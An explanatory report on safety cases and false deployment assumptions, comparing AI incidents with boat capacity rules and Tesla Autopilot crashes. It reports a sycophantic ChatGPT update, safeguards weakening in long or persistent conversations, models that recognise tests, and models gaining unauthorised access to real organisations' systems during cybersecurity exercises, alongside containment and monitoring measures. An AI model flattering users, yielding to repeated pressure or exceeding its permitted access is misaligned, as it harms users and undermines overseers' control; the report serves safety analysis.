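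Lee and colleagues want to make safety cases easier to build and update. They classify the claims, arguments and evidence that developers use, and offer templates for combining them. They also propose three software tools: a builder that updates the case after each round of design or testing, a validator that regulators or accredited outsiders could use to check it, and a registry of verified versions. They illustrate their approach with an AI system that evaluates government tenders.

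One problem Lee and colleagues address is how to assess a system when nobody has a reliable set of right answers. Developers then often argue that the new system is no worse than the people or software already doing the job. Lee and colleagues note that those people and software were often never formally certified. The comparison therefore assumes that the old way was acceptable, much as the *Lady D*'s limit assumed that the *Fells Point Princess* had passed a proper test. It also assumes that people will use the new system about as much as the old one, because an AI tool with a human assessor's error rate makes more errors if it handles more cases.

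### What a decision-maker has to understand

A written assumption is of little use if the person approving the system doesn't understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that this risk is growing because companies are making decisions faster and AI tools can now produce documents that look coherent even when nobody has thought them through.

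Under their method, published in August, a decision-maker must understand four things: the safety argument, the decision, the reason for choosing it over alternatives, and the "system-in-context". The last is a description of the system and its operating environment, so it includes most of the deployment assumptions described above. The decision-maker should also be able to predict how the argument would change if the system's boundary moved or someone used the system for a different purpose.

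The decision-maker then signs a personal statement listing what they do not understand. For each item, they state how well they understand it and whether their decision depends on understanding it. A manager can rely on a test's result, for example, without knowing how the test works. If the decision does depend on something the manager does not understand, they must learn it, give a good reason for trusting somebody else's understanding, or refuse to decide. The leader of the Nimrod project team, who relied on BAE and QinetiQ without checking that they had finished their work, would have had to explain why he trusted them.

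Barrett and colleagues also ask authors to identify simplifications that are false but "true enough" for the decision. The boat test's assumed average of 185 pounds per passenger is close to what they mean, since it does little harm as long as the real average is near it.

The authors tried their method on a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of its product code. They used Google DeepMind's scheming case as a possible component of RobotCorp's own safety case, but withdrew an inherited argument about oversight. They also raised three timing problems: there could be a delay between detecting bad code and responding to it, the agent could become more capable while the safety claim was still in force, and some of its code might already be in robots that customers had bought.

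This trial shows that people who know the method can apply it to an example they invented. The tests designed to measure a decision-maker's understanding were not given to anyone, so there is no evidence yet that the method improves decisions. The finding about customers is more immediately useful. A company like RobotCorp would benefit from a safety case for the model it buys, which it could include in its own safety case. Frontier developers do not currently provide one, so the customer has to guess what the developer assumed about how the model would be used.

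### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, addresses development. The company thinks it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. It would like this documentation to become a full safety case but calls that goal "aspirational", because each new level of AI ability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

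OpenAI lists evidence that such a case should contain. The most detailed press account is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. It describes three technical conditions that the training team would have to address:

- Training does not teach the model to misbehave. People and software review the training tasks, and the company tracks whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour to them.
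- Containment holds. The company secures the environment in which the model runs, keeps attacking it to find weaknesses, and stores records that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring works. Monitors catch the known kinds of misbehaviour, and a run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

These are assumptions about the setting of a training run, and OpenAI wants evidence for each of them before the run starts or continues. Another staff member must also look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check whether the argument is valid. Kelly complained that organisations often lack someone with the skill to challenge a safety case, and the dissent report would at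 least assign someone that job.

The guidelines also cover assumptions that turn out to be false. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI would activate a plan to pause all affected runs. In February 1991, by contrast, the Patriot Project Office warned users that very long running times could shift the range gate but did not say how long was too long, and Alpha Battery kept its system running.

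In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully. But he doubts that meeting every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on lists. A list can cover only the problems its writers have thought of, and this applies to the deployment assumptions listed in this section too.

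According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment. A safety case could therefore satisfy them without mentioning users. This is the opposite of the gap that Feakins and colleagues criticised in AI safety cases, which they said covered release but neglected development.

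The US government's guidance from October also concentrates on training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine an operator's controls. One is to confirm that containment is working before the agents resume work, so a developer should recheck this assumption after an incident.

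In November OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases, and described how it assesses a model at three stages: research, use by its own employees and release to the public. A model needs a new safety review before moving to the next stage because the company relies on different protections at each one. During research it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, the company relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. However, the number of users can grow and their habits can change while the model stays at the same stage.

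## Where have assumptions about the use of AI systems proved false?

People have used AI systems for more personal matters, for longer and with less attention than developers' tests allowed for. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within a week because the model had become too eager to please, a trait none of its tests measured. Four months later the company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that it had tested models on machines that it wrongly believed had no live internet connection. Drivers have died in Tesla cars while relying on a system that required them to watch the road.

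The assessments that failed in these cases were test results, release reviews and instructions to users. None of the main accounts describes a written safety case, and OpenAI first reported introducing safety cases in November 2026.

### The ChatGPT update that was too agreeable

In spring 2025, ChatGPT's main model was GPT-4o, whose personality and helpfulness OpenAI updated every few months. On 24 April it began releasing a version that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users when it should have been honest. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see the problem in feedback and early usage. They changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous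 version, which took about a day.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, and safety tests that checked for dangerous answers. Experts also spent time talking to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions by measures such as how often people click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The automated results generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the new version, but some of the experts thought its behaviour was slightly off.

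OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and company researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Managers weighed good figures against the experts' unease and released the update. OpenAI now calls this the wrong decision.

OpenAI assumed in its A/B test that if people approve of an answer, it is good for them. That is reasonable when a user wants a recipe, but not when a user wants support for a bad decision. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals used in training. So OpenAI trained the model partly to win users' approval, then took their approval as evidence that the training had worked. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT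 changes over time.

The tests also reflected an outdated operational profile. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though they included some questions about suicide and health. People had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI says it saw less of a year earlier. The company admits this use had not been a primary focus. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

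Growing use of the model for personal advice made its sycophancy more dangerous but did not cause it. OpenAI gives no figure for that growth. A sycophancy test would have been useful under the old pattern of use too, so this is partly a case of a missing test and only partly one of a false deployment assumption.

It is also uncertain which training changes caused the sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment is that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effects of the changes. Its account does not identify anyone the update harmed. OpenAI later acknowledged that GPT-4o had in some instances failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but it was referring to the model in general, not specifically to the version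 it withdrew.

### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) disclosed that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, the model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. Anyone who relied on tests with short conversations was assuming that the safeguards would hold in long ones.

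OpenAI admits that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which it says it learned over time, but it does not say how often they failed or how long a conversation had to be. It published the statement after what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. By February 2026, a California court had combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into a single proceeding, and lawyers planned to file more, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The company asked people to reserve judgement until the facts had emerged in court. At that point, the claim that weakened safeguards had caused any particular death was still an allegation.

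Two months after the August statement, OpenAI reported better results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Its latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in a test set of long conversations, built from real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. The failure rate in ordinary use could therefore be well below 5 per cent. But many people are at risk. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so the same share would be about 1.35 million people a week.

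An improvement in one model may not carry over to the next. In November 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 on the company's mental health tests. These tests typically used very long conversations that already contained bad answers from earlier models.

Such tests are limited because the user's messages are fixed in advance and can't respond to what the new model writes. For the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI used simulated users who reply to the model, and it counted every answer instead of only the last. The new model did about as well as its predecessor. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers when it tried the model with real users, but it noted disparities between its laboratory tests and those trials that it still had to investigate.

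Later that month, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that an update had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm, and by 16 per cent for harm to others. Without a starting rate, the effect on users is hard to judge. If the figures are relative, a 50 per cent improvement could be a rise from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90. The update also gave the model short notes about serious warning signs from earlier conversations, to address risks that become clear only across several conversations.

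### The same warning signs, together or spread out

The company made all of those measurements itself. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, independently tested six models from five developers. Working with three mental health support workers in London, they wrote a 21-message conversation in which a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend or cooking with what is in the kitchen. They then added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. No single sign was meant to amount to a crisis, but together they should cause concern.

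One version put all five signs in the last message, while the other introduced them one at a time in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The researchers graded the model's final answer on a five-step scale, from not acknowledging the distress to putting the person's safety before the task. Two of the support workers independently decided how strong a response each scenario needed, and the researchers used the lower standard when the two disagreed.

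| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the signs were spread out. Only one worker, in one of the nine scenarios, thought a weaker response would be enough.

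The 3 per cent figures look worse than they are because the standard was demanding. In eight of the nine scenarios, the support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion to seek help, so GPT-5.5 failed in many conversations where it offered some support. Even by the milder measure in the last column, its rate fell from 100 to 71 per cent when the signs were spread out, and Grok's fell from 96 to 31 per cent.

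The study shows that models respond less to signs that arrive gradually, as they are more likely to in long conversations. It does not show that length itself weakens safeguards, because both versions of the conversation had 21 messages. An earlier experiment that Peart and colleagues discuss could not isolate the effect of gradual signs, because the version with everything in one prompt also included an instruction to consider all the earlier statements.

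The results also don't contradict OpenAI's figure of more than 95 per cent. OpenAI's long conversations concerned people who asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, whereas these users never mentioned a crisis. The researchers used the models through an API, with reasoning switched off and without the instructions, filters and memory that a consumer product adds, so a ChatGPT user might get a better response than GPT-5.5 gave here. An Anthropic model graded the answers and could conceivably have favoured Anthropic's own models, but its grades closely matched those of a researcher who graded 80 of the answers without knowing which version they came from.

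It's unclear why the two Claude models did so much better. Peart and colleagues suggest the reason may be that Anthropic's guidelines call for its models to protect users' interests even when nobody has requested it, while OpenAI's give more weight to what the user has asked for. But they say their data can't show whether the guidelines caused the difference.

### A user who does not give up

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested the effect of conversation length on three open-weight models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. They used two harmful requests, one for specialist medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing for an answer. A separate program labelled each reply as safe or unsafe.

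The first answer was safe in 85 to 100 per cent of conversations, depending on the model and the request. The range was 38 to 61 per cent by the sixth answer and 15 to 44 per cent by the 51st. The sharpest fall came early. On the medical request, for example, OpenAI's model went from 90 per cent at the first answer to 46 per cent at the sixth and 28 per cent at the 51st.

In the later part of the conversations, the answers continued to get worse even though the labelling program rated the simulated user's messages as increasingly harmless. This makes it less likely that the answers got worse because the user became better at asking. Salmani and Lewis think the earlier concessions, which stay in the conversation, make further ones more likely. They are cautious about this because a message that looks harmless may still serve a harmful aim.

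This is good evidence that a model's safe first answer to a harmful request doesn't predict its answer the fiftieth time, but weak evidence about the largest commercial models or about ordinary users, who rarely repeat a harmful request 50 times. The researchers call their work a proof of concept.

Two benchmarks also show that a model's safety on single requests may not hold in shorter conversations. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 6.5 after one further exchange and to 5.5 after two. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), models that did well on single requests tended to do well in conversations too, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but one model fell from third on single requests to eighth in conversations, and another rose from sixth to first. A buyer who chose a chatbot for teenagers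 by its single-request score could therefore pick one that is less safe in conversation than the alternatives.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A model can also pass its tests because the queries that would make it fail are rare, then receive some of them when it answers billions of queries in deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from a small test. This was an experiment, and no deployed model failed.

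The method is based on a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model gives a particular harmful answer when asked that query once. It also takes into account how close each query came to causing a failure, while the 3 / n limit uses only the number of failures in a test.

Researchers can measure such small probabilities because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. They can multiply the probabilities of the pieces in a sentence to get the whole sentence's probability without waiting for the model to write it. They can then rank the queries from most to least dangerous.

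Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. The method assumes that when n is large,

−log Q(n) = C / nᵏ

where C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten most dangerous queries in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In practice it means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the logarithm by the same amount. In this invented example, the amount is two:

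| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer from the most dangerous one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 (10⁻²) | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 (10⁻¹) | forecast |

A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure, yet the forecast is that one query in 100,000 will cause a failure one time in ten. The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the most dangerous of the 1,000 queries had a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast would drop from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 90.

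Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model generate 100,000 queries, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 of them, and checked the forecasts against groups of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

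The other forecasts could be far off. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72 per cent of the forecasts were within one power of ten, the rest must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of more than 3,000 (assuming both figures cover the same forecasts). The absolute errors were small, averaging under 0.02, because most of the probabilities were tiny.

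A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. This method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous, were too low 72 per cent of the time.

Small risks can also add up across many queries, even when no single query is dangerous. If 500,000 queries each have a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 39 per cent. When the researchers forecast this total risk from 1,000 queries, their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

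For most of these results, the researchers measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, they collected at least 100 answers to each query and looked for a key word. There, 75 per cent of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query would work in more than half of attempts. The researchers also forecast the probability that a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions, with an average error of 0.05.

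Jones and colleagues never compared a forecast with real use. Their largest set of queries was at most a thousand times the size of the test, because generating billions would have cost too much. They think forecasting for billions would need only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from a thousand queries to a billion is a factor of a million, twice as far on a logarithmic scale as anything they checked. In one of their experiments, the forecasts were too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further.

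The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and the researchers did not study what happens when the distributions differ. They note that attackers adapt to a model and that people find new uses for it. A forecast based on ChatGPT conversations from early 2024 would have given too little weight to personal advice, even if the formula was accurate.

### A test network with an open connection

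Anthropic made a false assumption about the conditions of a test. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine on a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic ran the exercises with Irregular, an outside company that supplied the practice networks.

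Anthropic believed the machines had no internet access and told the models so, but the machines had a live connection. The company blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither of them knew about the connection until late July.

Several other decisions were safe only if the network was sealed:

- The models ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse, because the aim was to measure everything they could do.
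- The instructions set no limits on where a model could look for the hidden information.
- A made-up company in one exercise had the same name as a real website.
- A document in another exercise told employees to install a software package that did not exist on the public registry, so anybody who could reach the registry could publish one under that name.

A shared name or a missing package could not have done any harm on a closed network. The designers of the exercises assumed the network was isolated, so they had no reason to worry about either. Because that one assumption was false, several protections were lost at once.

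On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic began to search its records for anything similar. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and by 24 July it had identified the three incidents, which its routine checks had not found. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, and the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

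The failure went unnoticed for about three months, although the evidence was in Anthropic's records from the start. The company concedes that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before the tests, watched the logs during them or read the records more thoroughly. Checking for a live connection is much easier than finding out how millions of people use a chatbot, because it involves a limited number of machines that the testers control.

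Accounts differ on how much the network was to blame. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment. Anthropic says they used an open path and did not deliberately try to escape. Anthropic's description better fits the facts it has published, because the environment was never closed. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, but accepts that the distinction isn't sharp and that some of the models' conduct fell short.

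What happened clearly could not have happened without the open connection. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions would probably also have prevented it, but this is less certain, and Anthropic is an interested party. When Anthropic published its account, Irregular was conducting its own investigation, and Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

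### Drivers who were not watching the road

Tesla's Autopilot controls a car's speed and steering but depends on the driver to watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. Tesla designed the steering function for limited-access highways, which have no cross traffic, but drivers could switch it on outside this operational design domain.

The NTSB investigated four crashes that happened between 2016 and 2019 while Tesla's Autopilot was on. In the first, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla hit a truck crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. He had set the speed to 74 miles per hour, and neither he nor the car braked. New Equipment Digest reports that his hands had been on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. The NTSB concluded that Autopilot's design allowed him to stop paying attention for long periods and to use the system in ways Tesla had warned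 against.

The car monitored its driver only through the steering wheel. According to Axios' *Tesla's safeguards 'lacking' in self-driving car crash* (2017), sensors measured turning force to tell whether somebody was holding the wheel, and the NTSB recommended a better method, such as tracking the driver's eyes. Holding the wheel is weak evidence of attention, because a driver can do it while reading a phone.

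In March 2018, Tesla's Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and into the paved triangle between a freeway and an exit ramp. The car hit a barrier at about 71 miles per hour, killing the driver. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) gives the probable cause as Autopilot's limitations and the driver's failure to respond. He was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on the system. The report lists the car's ineffective monitoring of its driver as a contributing factor. The crash cushion in front of the barrier was already damaged, which made his injuries worse.

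The Mountain View crash happened on a freeway, so it is evidence about driver attention but not about use on the wrong kind of road. The Williston crash is evidence about both, as is a similar crash with a truck in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. The recorded data show that Autopilot was on and that the drivers did not react. That they trusted the system too much is an inference, though a well-supported one. If the car had refused to engage Autopilot on the road near Williston, its driver would have had to steer and would probably have seen the truck.

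Four crashes also can't show how common inattention or use on unsuitable roads is, or whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. Answering those questions would require data on how many miles people drive with Autopilot, on which roads and with what results. The NTSB listed the lack of such data among the safety issues in its Williston investigation.

The NTSB can only make recommendations, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates cars. After Williston, the NTSB asked manufacturers to prevent drivers from using partial automation in conditions it wasn't designed for, and to monitor drivers more effectively. After Mountain View, it made nine more recommendations (CollisionWeek, 2020). In one, quoted in NHTSA's reply (NHTSA, 2020), it asked the agency to evaluate whether foreseeable misuse of Autopilot, and the ability to use it outside its intended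 domain, posed an unreasonable risk.

In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the checks on drivers. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had been enough. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* shows that in September 2024 the board closed a recommendation on limiting partial automation to suitable conditions. It still lists the board's findings that there are no performance standards for partial automation or driver monitoring, and no requirement for cars to record how their automation was operating.

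## How can deployment assumptions be checked after approval?

A regulator or operator can update the assumed figure, measure the real conditions, restrict the system to conditions it can handle, or monitor its use and withdraw approval when an assumption fails. The Coast Guard considered all four after the *Lady D* and *Ethan Allen* capsized. It updated the assumed figure, made measurement optional, and mostly rejected restrictions and monitoring. AI companies rely mainly on monitoring, which has exposed several false assumptions since 2025, but usually after the system was in use.

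### Updating the assumed weight

The Coast Guard's old figure of 160 pounds per person was probably accurate when it was introduced. In the early 1960s, the average American adult weighed about 154 pounds without clothes, or 161 with 7.5 pounds of clothing. By 2002, federal health surveys put the average at 177.7 pounds without clothes, a gain of just over 24 pounds. For protected waters, the Coast Guard used 140 pounds, assuming that some of the passengers were children.

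Replacing these figures took more than seven years. In April 2006, two years after the *Lady D* capsized, the U.S. Coast Guard asked owners in *Domestic Vessel Passenger Weights* (2006) to voluntarily use 185 pounds per passenger. It calculated that number by adding 7.5 pounds for clothing to 177.7, then checked it by adding the 24-pound gain to the old 160, which gave almost the same answer. It proposed a binding rule in 2008, issued it in December 2010 and brought the new weight into force in December 2011. That gave owners about a year to comply, although seventeen commenters on the proposal had wanted them to have five years or more.

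The rule also contains a formula for future updates, which CustomsMobile's *Title 46* reproduces:

A = (M + F) / 2 + 7.5

Here M and F are the average weights in pounds of American men and women aged 20 and over, and A is rounded to the nearest pound. The Coast Guard must repeat the calculation whenever the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes new averages. The result replaces the current figure only if it is at least 10 pounds higher, so the next update requires a result of at least 195 pounds.

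| Survey years | Men | Women | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | 199.8 lb | 170.8 lb | 193 lb |
| August 2021–August 2023 | 199.0 lb | 171.8 lb | 193 lb |

The first row uses the averages in CDC's *Body Measurements*, and the second uses those in *Anthropometric Reference Data for Children and Adults* (Fryar, Gu and colleagues, 2025). Both results are 8 pounds above the official figure and 2 pounds short of the threshold. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Assumed Average Weight Per Person (AAWPP)* could therefore state that, as of 2021, the data did not support a change. That page dates from November 2023 and does not cover the 2025 survey, which would not have changed the conclusion. The regulation still gave 185 pounds in February 2026.

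The Coast Guard therefore knows, or can easily work out, that its figure is about 4 per cent too low for the average adult. The tour boat in the first example passed its test with 25 people at 185 pounds each and would reach its limit at about 193 pounds each. Fully updating the figure would reduce its capacity by two people, because 25 × 185 / 193 is just under 24 and owners must round down.

Whether the threshold has been reached is also less certain than the rule implies. After rounding, a further rise of only 1.6 pounds in average body weight would trigger an update. Fryar and colleagues give standard errors of 2.0 pounds for men and 1.7 for women, so the combined average has a standard error of about 1.3 pounds if the two are independent. A different sample of the same population could quite easily have triggered an update. Only 25.6 per cent of the people selected took part in the examinations,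 although the researchers adjusted their results for this.

### Why the threshold is 10 pounds

The Coast Guard originally proposed updating the assumed passenger weight after every new survey. Owners objected that they could not plan around a number that kept changing, and 23 commenters wanted updates only when the risk had grown significantly. The agency settled on a threshold of 10 pounds by analogy with an existing standard, which requires a new stability test if a vessel's empty weight changes by more than 2 per cent. It reasoned that 10 pounds is about 5 per cent of a passenger's weight, and that passengers make up only part of a loaded vessel's weight, so the total changes by about 2 per cent (U.S. Coast Guard, 2010).

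That works only if passengers make up less than about 37 per cent of the loaded weight, since 10 / 185 is 5.4 per cent and 37 per cent of that is 2 per cent. On a small, light boat with a full deck, they may make up more. Pontoon boats are often light, and they lose stability fastest when overloaded, so the threshold is probably least suitable for the kind of boat that prompted the rule.

The process is slow even when the threshold is met. The latest survey ended in August 2023, and the CDC published it in June 2025. An update normally takes effect a year after the Coast Guard announces it, so even without further delay the new figure would have been almost three years old when it took effect. The Coast Guard can shorten the notice for urgent safety reasons, and it can delay or skip an update if it explains why.

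A national average passenger weight may not fit a particular boat, so the local inspection officer can approve a lower figure for a boat that carries many children or require a higher one for a boat that carries heavier people. Owners have a reason to request a lower figure, because it allows more passengers, but gain nothing by requesting a higher one.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faces the same problem with airline passengers but reached a different number from the same surveys. Its 2005 guidance used 189 pounds for a passenger in winter without carry-on bags, which apparently included 10 pounds of clothing and 10 of personal items. That leaves 169 pounds for the person, almost 9 less than the Coast Guard's 177.7, or about 165 pounds less for 19 passengers. The FAA had calculated its figure from the CDC's data instead of using the published averages. In May 2019, the FAA replaced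 this guidance with AC 120-27F, which Fryar and colleagues cite as an application of the survey data, but the Coast Guard's page on passenger weight still lists the 2005 version.

### What the new weight cost and what it left uncorrected

The 185-pound rule affected an estimated 6,073 vessels. About 19 per cent needed a new stability test and had to carry fewer people. Another 58 per cent needed a test or calculations but could keep their passenger limits, and the rest needed only new paperwork. The U.S. Coast Guard estimated the total ten-year cost at $24.6 million to $44.2 million, or an average of about $5,700 per vessel.

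Some owners lost much more passenger capacity. PDB Magazine's *Coast Guard weight restriction goes into effect* (2011) reports that a Miami charter yacht's limit fell from 49 passengers to 35. The new assumed weight per person would by itself have reduced the limit to 42 if the old limit assumed 160 pounds, or to 37 if it assumed 140. The crew's extra weight or a new stability test may explain the rest of the reduction.

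The agency expected operators to lose a modest amount of revenue overall because small passenger vessels sail on average 50 to 60 per cent full. It estimated that the new limit would force operators to turn passengers away on only 3 to 6 per cent of trips, although operators complained that demand is concentrated in summer. Those trips are also the ones on which the old limit allowed an overload.

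The Coast Guard valued a prevented death at $6.3 million. The rule costs an average of $4.9 million a year, so it pays for itself if it prevents about four deaths every five years, or one accident on the scale of the *Ethan Allen* about every 25 years. Nobody can show that it prevents that many. Nine commenters objected to the safety case for the rule, and several cited a 2005 Coast Guard study that had found no casualties directly attributable to heavier passengers. The agency replied that accidents usually have several causes and that weight had been a possible factor in both capsizings. The reply is fair, but heavier passengers were the lesser cause of the overload on both boats, so it would be wrong to attribute all 25 deaths to the old weight figure.

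The easiest way to comply also preserved older mistakes. In a 2011 policy letter, the U.S. Coast Guard described five methods, the first of which simply scales the existing limit:

new capacity = old capacity × old assumed weight / 185

For the *Lady D*, this formula gives 25 × 140 / 185, or 18 people after rounding down. Under the correct test, it could carry 1,960 pounds, which allows only 10 people. An owner who used the formula would have followed the new rule and still carried almost twice the safe number, because the formula assumes that the old stability test was right. The other methods included new calculations, a new test, and weighing the people on board. Each could have revealed or avoided at least part of the error.

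### Measuring the load at the dock

Crews can measure a boat's load on the day instead of relying on a national average for passenger weight. After the *Lady D* accident, the NTSB suggested that crews could add up people's actual weights as they boarded, or that owners could paint a line on the hull showing how deep the boat should sit under its maximum load. It later favoured the line because any crew member could read it.

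In April 2005 the Coast Guard rejected limiting the actual weight on board because typical operators had no accurate way to determine it. A year later, its voluntary measures included weighing people and their belongings on the dock as one of three options for boats that had taken the simplified tests. The 2010 rule also accepts this method. The Coast Guard's objection was a good reason not to make weighing compulsory, but bathroom scales are common, and an operator who would otherwise have to carry fewer passengers may be willing to use them.

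Commenters raised more practical objections to the hull mark, saying that wakes, waves and docking arrangements make it hard to read and that passengers moving about during boarding change the reading. The Coast Guard agreed that a mark suits many vessels but may reveal only gross overloading. An extra 710 pounds lowered the *Lady D* by about an inch, so a half-inch error in reading the mark would be an error of about 355 pounds, or two passengers. A mark at the right height would still have shown that the boat was overloaded in the accident, when it carried 2,250 pounds more than the correct limit.

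A mark also reflects weight that nobody thought to count, such as new windows, stored equipment or water soaked into wood and foam. It cannot show how high the weight sits or how much wind a canopy catches. Those were the main ways the *Ethan Allen*'s canopy made the boat less stable, so a mark based on the boat's original test would have made it look safer than it was.

The final rule requires the master to account for the total weight of passengers and other variable loads before each trip, but lets the master choose the method. The master can read a draft or loading mark, add up individual weights (measured or estimated), or count the people and multiply by 185 pounds. Counting is the quickest method and probably the most common, but it measures only the number of people. The Coast Guard extended the requirement for draft or loading marks to boats of up to 65 feet whose stability had been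 established by detailed calculations, but not to those that had passed a simplified test.

Container shipping has gone further towards compulsory measurement. Since July 2016, the international SOLAS convention has required shippers to provide a verified weight for each packed container before a ship loads it. They can weigh the packed container, or weigh its contents and add the weight of the empty container. This replaces an unsupported declaration with a measurement, but the shipper still does the measuring and may be careless or declare too little to save money.

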